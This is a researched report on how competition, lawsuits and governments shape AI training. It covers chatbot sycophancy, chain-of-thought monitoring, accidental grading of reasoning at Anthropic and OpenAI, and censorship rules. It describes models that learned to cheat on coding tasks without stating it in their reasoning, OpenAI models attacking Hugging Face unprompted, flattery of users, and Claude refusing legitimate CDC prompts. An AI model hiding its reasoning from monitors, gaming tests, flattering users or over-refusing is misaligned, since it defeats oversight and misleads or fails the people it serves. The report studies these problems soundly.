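This was a substantial change to training, and OpenAI had kept its promise to measure the problem. But a model trained against a score can learn forms of flattery that the scoring system misses, and Georgetown Law reported that experts had warned of subtler sycophancy that would be harder to detect. OpenAI also continued to rely partly on which responses users preferred to train the software that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question.

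Many users found GPT-5 cold. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back and that Altman admitted botching the launch. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about this. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. In December, with Google's Gemini gaining ground, Altman declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy investors.

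OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from subscribers who missed GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. In its safety document for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the version for quick answers did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on tests of mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August version. The decline was small and could have other causes, but a warmer manner is a plausible one, because a *Nature* paper from April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

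OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted, partly over the newer model's colder personality. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. The retirement is better evidence of concern for safety than the 2025 rollback, because OpenAI went against paying customers who wanted to keep the model.

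The decision was not expensive, though. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could mean hundreds of thousands of people, each paying at least $20 a month. If 500,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year. That is little more than 1% of the nearly $10 billion it expected from ChatGPT in 2025, and most of them probably did not cancel. Lawsuits had also made the model more expensive to keep. OpenAI had given way in August, when the backlash was much larger.

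### How much agreement do people want?

Experiments on whether users like sycophancy seem to have conflicting results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans discuss choices, such as how to invest or how much to give away, with one of two chatbots. One imitated ChatGPT's usual manner, and 62% of its arguments supported what the user was already inclined to do. The researchers instructed the other to be more supportive, which raised the figure to 77%. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be due to chance.

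Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. The popular model had much the same effect as the validating one.

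The findings are compatible if chatbots already agree with people about as much as most people like. A lab would then gain nothing by adding flattery but would lose users by removing it. This is an inference that neither experiment tested, and their topics differed; people may want more comfort about a relationship than about an investment. But it fits what happened to OpenAI, which drew complaints when its chatbot became more flattering in April and when it became less flattering in August. If the inference is right, competition for users makes sycophancy harder to reduce, even when the technical fix is simple, but does not make chatbots steadily more sycophantic. Lee also cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to merely agree cut answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

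### Sycophancy across the industry

Other companies' chatbots are sycophantic too. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) summarises a study that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the answers with people's. Human respondents endorsed the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. Meta's Llama model had the highest rate, at 94%. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum, all of which had led most commenters to blame the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

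Conlon and Schwardmann covered more of the market, sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used another AI model to count the arguments for and against what the user was leaning towards. All 102 models gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The researchers found no significant trend in this balance since 2024, which is evidence against companies competing to make their chatbots more flattering. They suggest that companies may already have reached the level of flattery users prefer.

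That flat trend does not necessarily contradict the large fall that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, because the two tests measure different things. A model can stop flattering its user and still mention mostly the arguments that the user wants to hear. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways in which researchers define and measure sycophancy, and noted that existing work does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A ranking of labs could therefore change with the definition used.

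There are good reasons to expect less flattery from the chatbots of firms that sell mainly to businesses. A coding assistant that approves a faulty plan costs its buyer money, and the manager who pays for it is often not the person it flatters. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, built a test for sycophancy in 2022, years before OpenAI made such tests part of its launches. Anthropic did not yet have a chatbot on general sale, so its founders' research interests explain the test better than customer demand does.

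These measurements do not establish whether the pursuit of users has changed training. Llama's high score may not reflect Meta's dependence on consumer advertising, because Meta gave the model away for other developers to build on. Anthropic's models also leaned towards the user in Conlon and Schwardmann's test, so selling to businesses has not eliminated the tendency. Both kinds of lab train on human judgements, which can reward flattery even if a lab is not trying to gain daily users. They also sell closely related models to businesses and consumers, so behaviour learned from one group can reach the other.

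A cleaner comparison would be to train one model with and without consumer ratings, keeping everything else the same. OpenAI is well placed to run that experiment on GPT-4o because it knows what went into each version.

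## Does competition make models' reasoning harder to check?

User ratings affect the answers people read, but commercial pressure could also affect text that most users never see. A reasoning model writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before answering. It often includes plans and doubts that the answer leaves out, so a lab can have people or another AI model check it for signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, defines monitorability as how well an overseer can work out, from a system's behaviour and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working properly. Competition could reduce monitorability if readable reasoning makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable.

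### Why labs try not to score the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model's written reasoning can reveal more than its answer. In reinforcement learning, the lab's software normally scores the final answer, and training changes the reasoning only through its effect on that score. The reasoning may therefore still contain things that the lab trains answers not to show, such as an intention to misbehave. The group, which included researchers from rival labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asked developers to keep reasoning readable and to measure and report how well it can be monitored.

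This candour can disappear if the lab starts scoring the reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the automatic test half the time, while cheating always passes. If each pass earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.5 on average and cheating earns 1. The lab then cuts the reward to 0 whenever the reasoning states an intention to cheat. Open cheating now earns less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. If the model tries this during training, the reward reinforces it, and the model continues to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

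In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor it. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. They then trained another version with a penalty for stating bad intentions in its reasoning. A little of this training reduced cheating, but with more of it the model cheated often without stating its intention, and the monitor missed it. They recommended that labs avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even though this means giving up a quick way to improve behaviour.

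Leaving the reasoning unscored may not be enough to keep it easy to check. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the scored answer, so training on one can affect the other. In its experiments, faulty reward signals also made the reasoning harder to check.

### Four commercial reasons to give it up

Long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor but costs more to run. For example, if a large model needs 1,000 words of reasoning at $20 per million words, and a small one needs 6,000 words at $5 per million to do equally well, the small model costs 3 cents an answer instead of 2. Few customers would pay the extra cent for reasoning they never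 see, and at 100 million answers a day it adds up to $1 million daily.

Labs do economise on their models' reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, lists an Anthropic setting that adjusts how much its models reason. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, says that the model writes less reasoning than its predecessor, which leaves a monitor less to check. Neither fact shows that a lab knowingly sacrificed monitorability to save money, since a model may also write less reasoning because it is more capable.

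A lab may also want to stop rivals from training their own models on its models' reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users, along with user experience and the option of monitoring it. This is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive. OpenAI still shows customers only summaries, and *Beyond Training* found that some Claude models omit the reasoning by default. A lab can still read the reasoning it hides from customers. Hiding it may even help keep it monitorable, because the lab has less reason to train it to look presentable. But outside researchers and customers have to trust the lab's account of what the reasoning contains.

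A lab that shows its models' reasoning has a reason to make it tidy and inoffensive. There is some evidence that Anthropic has trained models this way. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that the model's early training used transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. The earliest had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic did not say whether it had wanted to please users, protect its reputation or make the models safer, so this does not show a commercial motive.

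The last reason is that a model might work better if it did less of its reasoning in words. An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce each piece of text. In a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, the model runs some of those layers repeatedly before producing each piece. This lets it do more work between words, but that work leaves no readable text. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that OpenAI had used the technique in part of Astra. The technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, and many businesses are complaining about the cost of frontier models. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which broke the story, reported that the technique had also improved the model's performance.

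Of the four reasons, this one has the clearest evidence that a lab accepted a risk to monitoring for a better product. But OpenAI also limited how far it went. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the longest chain of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 joint paper, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" started by confused reporting. His statement relieved some critics who had first feared a model that reasons mostly without words.

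Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. If more loops make a better model, a lab that uses only a few gives an advantage to any rival that uses more, as a cautious firm does in the race models. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wanted frontier labs to jointly commit to never training such a model at full scale.

Labs also have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. A lab that cannot investigate such incidents will struggle to prevent the next one or reassure its customers. But outsiders would share the damage from an undetected failure, so a lab acting in its own interest will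 probably protect readability less than is best for society.

### Anthropic's training error

Anthropic's policy is to keep reasoning out of the reward, but it has not always done so. In the Mythos Preview risk assessment, it disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

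How much harm this did depends on how the scoring software used the text. If a program checked only whether a spreadsheet had the right total, the reasoning would not affect the score. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which predict which outputs people would favour, and these might give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning included a plan to cheat. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model, but considers some effect on its ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets plausible. In one reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on maths problems, so the original wording probably carried no hidden code, although the test cannot show whether the model leaves important things out.

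Anthropic had made this kind of error before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* drew attention to a separate fault that had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued that a company that keeps making this mistake cannot be sure its other safety measures work as planned. The consequences would be worse with more dangerous models, and when AI systems do more of the development themselves.

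Redwood guessed that somebody could have found the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It suggested inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring software received. If 8% of examples contain the larger error, the chance of missing it in all 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood admitted that it was speculating about Anthropic's internal workings, and that a representative sample is harder to draw before any model has gone through the full training process.

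Redwood also praised Anthropic for reporting the problem, and did not regard it as typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic's case that its models were safe relied little on readable reasoning, so preserving it "was not a top priority". Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt did not think the accidents were the main reason Claude's reasoning seemed less revealing than that of OpenAI's models. He suspected that Claude does not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training on its answers also affects its reasoning.

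### Pressure, haste or a plain mistake

This error had no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic. Exposing the reasoning did not make training cheaper, and it weakened one of the company's own safety checks. Most of the exposure seems to have occurred in office work and computer use, which businesses pay for, but this may only be because the same people or code produced those tasks. If competition contributed to the error, it probably did so by leaving staff too little time to check.

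Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed that it too had accidentally scored some models' reasoning. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Two labs making the same type of error suggests that it is easy to make in complicated training software. It does not rule out haste, because both labs face the same competitive pressure.

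Internal records could show which explanation is right. Commercial pressure would be the best explanation if staff had proposed a check and managers had rejected it because of cost or a launch date, or if someone had noticed the exposure and kept it because test scores improved. If the cause was haste, the logs would record skipped reviews, and code written just before a launch would contain more faults. If the fault began in shared code written without a deadline, and appeared just as often in research never meant for sale, it would look like an ordinary engineering mistake.

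Anthropic's published account is consistent with an engineering mistake that lasted because nobody was assigned to look for it. Redwood suspected the same, picturing many teams building training tasks in parallel with no one responsible for checking them all. Anthropic could easily have paid for two weeks of someone's time, so the shortage was of attention rather than money. A rapid release schedule is a plausible reason for that shortage, but no public evidence establishes it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* noted Anthropic's concession that errors and limitations in its training, monitoring and testing reflected a standard of rigour that would not be enough for more capable models.

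### Better models are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) described the company's ability to rely on monitoring that reasoning as "progressively diminishing". Astra's system card reported a decrease in monitorability and warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave OpenAI much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

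AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Its December post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. AISI had cautioned that an earlier estimate, in Astra's system card, might be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

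Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by OpenAI, looked for the causes. They could not measure monitorability directly across every stage of development, so they used two stand-ins: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. The first improved as pretraining improved, which they measured by perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

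(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower that number. Base models with lower perplexity went on to do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without written reasoning.

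Better pretraining is one of the main things labs compete on, so a race for capability could make models harder to monitor even if no lab scored the reasoning or used loops, and no manager chose profit over readability. Without rivals, labs would probably still face the problem, but later and with more time to find other ways of monitoring.

Pretraining may not fully explain Astra's decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was too steep to fit the previous trend, and lists other possible causes, including recurrent depth and unnoticed pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI staff attributed the decline mainly to a jump in intelligence and denied that architecture or direct pressure was responsible. Korbak also reported that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Outsiders can't determine the cause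 because they don't know how OpenAI trained Astra.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. This stage uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression and another through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. If the method works on frontier models, keeping reasoning readable would add to the cost of training, and a lab's willingness to pay for it would be a good test of its priorities.

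OpenAI has put some effort into the problem, releasing many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use and adding results to the system cards of older models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that labs go further and report an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that outsiders can see where it first fails. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also promised not to accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

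## Have laws, lawsuits and government customers changed how models are trained?

Courts and governments can force a lab to make changes that customers can only request. But the lab can often meet their demands without retraining a model, by adding a filter, rewriting its terms of use or withholding a product.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Claims Journal, 2025) reported their allegation that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him dangerous information. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn its users. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025)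 that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's defence that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the April update that made ChatGPT more flattering, so withdrawing that update could not have fixed whatever went wrong in his case.

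Other families later sued too. By February 2026 a California court had combined several similar cases into one proceeding, and in October the campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model and released the new version on 3 October 2025, long before any trial. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's answers. The company used guides to good and bad behaviour to train the model and measure its progress. Besides retraining the model, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent sensitive conversations to safer models.

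The best evidence about training itself comes from tests that compare the two versions of the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that did not break the company's content rules:

| Subject of the test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
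| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Failures fell by about 90% on the first test and by a little under half on the two self-harm tests. These figures probably overstate the new model's improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any competent retraining would have raised the scores. It also used other AI models to grade the responses.

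Clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. They judged that undesirable answers had fallen by 39% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 52% in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% in those about emotional reliance. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that failures in real conversations had fallen by 65–80%, but the self-harm estimate includes the effect of added safeguards as well as the new model. Accuracy on a test of factual questions fell slightly after the retraining, from 46% to 44%. All these numbers come from OpenAI, the defendant, but they show that the model changed.

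OpenAI had started this work before the Raines sued. On 4 August, three weeks before the suit, it admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. More than 90 physicians had already helped it write scoring guides for long conversations. On the day of the suit, the company posted *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which mentions an update to GPT-5 already in progress. OpenAI said it had planned to wait until its next major update to write more on the subject, but did so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

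The suit and the publicity around it may have sped up the work and broadened it. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised a focused effort over the next 120 days, including parental controls within a month. These were mostly changes to the product.

The pattern of improvement also points, weakly, to causes other than the suit. The largest gains were on delusions and emotional reliance, whereas the Raines' case was about suicide. The press had been reporting on chatbots and delusions for months, as DESIblitz noted in its coverage of the August changes. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it had less room to improve there. The lawsuit more plausibly influenced the work on long conversations. OpenAI conceded on 26 August that safety training can degrade as a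 conversation grows, which is close to what the Raines alleged, and by October it had built a new set of tests for this problem.

Press reports and existing plans probably started the retraining, and litigation sped it up. Press and legal pressure are hard to separate because a lawsuit like this one is itself front-page news. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". That may be true, but as a defendant OpenAI has good reason not to describe its changes as a response to the lawsuit.

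### China's rules for public chatbots

China's rules regulate training far more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion of state power, among other things. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the fault through measures such as further training. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. The standard also says a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a chatbot that avoided every political topic would fail.

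A company could meet the refusal targets with a filter alone. Researchers can check whether the restrictions are in a Chinese model itself by downloading it and running it without the company's filters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with several DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center works for a rival government, but a commercial experiment supports its conclusion that the behaviour is in the weights. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and released a version that discussed them. The retraining changed only the model's weights and could not have removed a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

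For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3%. The Chinese models were also more restrictive when answering in English, for which uncensored text is plentiful. This suggests that developers trained in some of the behaviour on purpose, and that it doesn't all come from learning on a Chinese web that censors have already cleaned.

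This is the clearest case of a government changing how companies train models. The government made its demand in writing, the matching behaviour is in the models' weights, and foreign models used for comparison mostly lack it. The studies cannot show how much of the restriction the law requires, because a company that fears losing its licence to operate will probably train its models to withhold more than they have to.

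### The US order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and a supplier that breaks the resulting contract terms may have to pay for its model's removal. But a supplier can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so a lab could comply without changing its training.

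Labs published more about political bias after Trump signed the order. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors on its own test, and in November Anthropic released a test of even-handedness that compares answers to matched prompts from opposing political sides. The timing makes it hard to credit the order for changes in training. OpenAI launched GPT-5 just two weeks after the signing, too late for the order to have influenced most of the model's training, and Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

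Even earlier, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and reported that the new model refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta may have been anticipating what the new administration wanted, or it may have found that users dislike refusals. The order may have encouraged labs to measure and advertise neutrality, but there is no good public evidence that any lab retrained a model because of it. Labs can satisfy this kind of government demand by loosening restrictions on political questions, which can also please their users.

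### Thresholds measured in computing power

The EU and California use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In principle, a lab could shrink a training run to stay just under a threshold.

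A standard estimate of the operations needed for pretraining is

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. To stay under the EU line with a model of that size, it would have had to stop at about 4.1 trillion tokens and throw away almost three-quarters of the training. Meta released the model in July 2024, days after the EU published the final law, so it had committed most of the computation before the rules were settled. But lawmakers had agreed on the threshold the previous December, and Meta went nearly four times over it.

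A compute threshold affects training choices only for developers close to it. Labs already above it take on no new duties by using more compute, so the rule gives OpenAI or Google no reason to train a smaller flagship model. A start-up planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations might well cut it by a tenth to stay below the threshold. If many developers did so, estimates of training runs would cluster just below the threshold, but those estimates are usually too rough to show a 10% difference.

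A lab may use less computation for commercial reasons rather than to avoid a legal threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, and explained that OpenAI had found quicker returns in reinforcement learning than in larger pretraining runs. That reason would have applied without any law. Epoch AI also estimated that xAI's Grok 4, another 2025 model, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well above both legal thresholds. The available evidence suggests that thresholds do not determine the size of training runs at the largest labs.

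### Copyright, privacy and training data

Copyright law has changed where at least one lab gets its books. In a June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, then become less keen on training with them "for legal reasons". Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The reason comes from the company's internal records, which makes this unusually good evidence that legal concerns caused the change. The change may have had little effect on the resulting model, since a scanned novel contains much the same text as a pirated copy.

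Privacy regulators have mostly delayed the use of data. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to. It went ahead the following year with a revised process for users to object. In a court case with the same authority, X agreed to stop training its Grok chatbot on public posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August 2024. In both cases the regulator's request and the change in data are on record, but neither company has shown how the missing posts affected its models.

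### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until autumn 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

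Government customers had already influenced the models. Since March 2025 the military had been using Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work, which Anthropic advertised as less likely to refuse to handle classified material. The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why agencies would want such models. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Such customers push for fewer restrictions, and most people would think it reasonable for the CDC to get answers about diseases.

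The later dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the military used Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

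On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, its partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

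Hegseth formalized the label on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) noted that no American company had received it before. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the label, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government also retreated from Hegseth's broadest threat in court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances from government lawyers, including one that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

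The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and the other, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". In late March the California court blocked the government's measures while the case continued. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict.

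The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the older, narrower law. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with the California decision on the older law, so both rulings can stand.

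The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The California judge thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, and pointed to Michael's memo, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court thought the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, because he named both the term and the penalty before Amodei's public refusal. But a dispute over a term does not explain why the Pentagon did so much more than buy from someone else, or why other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on its Mythos model by April. Most likely, the refusal triggered the punishment and anger at the publicity made it harsher.

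On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it objected that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the petition, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open that month, and the label remained in force.

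There is no public evidence that Anthropic retrained Claude in response to any of this. The limits were in a contract, and the company kept them. But training was central to the appeals court's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. The majority replied that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes their behavior through training. On that view, ordinary safety training can make a supplier a security risk if the Pentagon fears that the next model will refuse an order.

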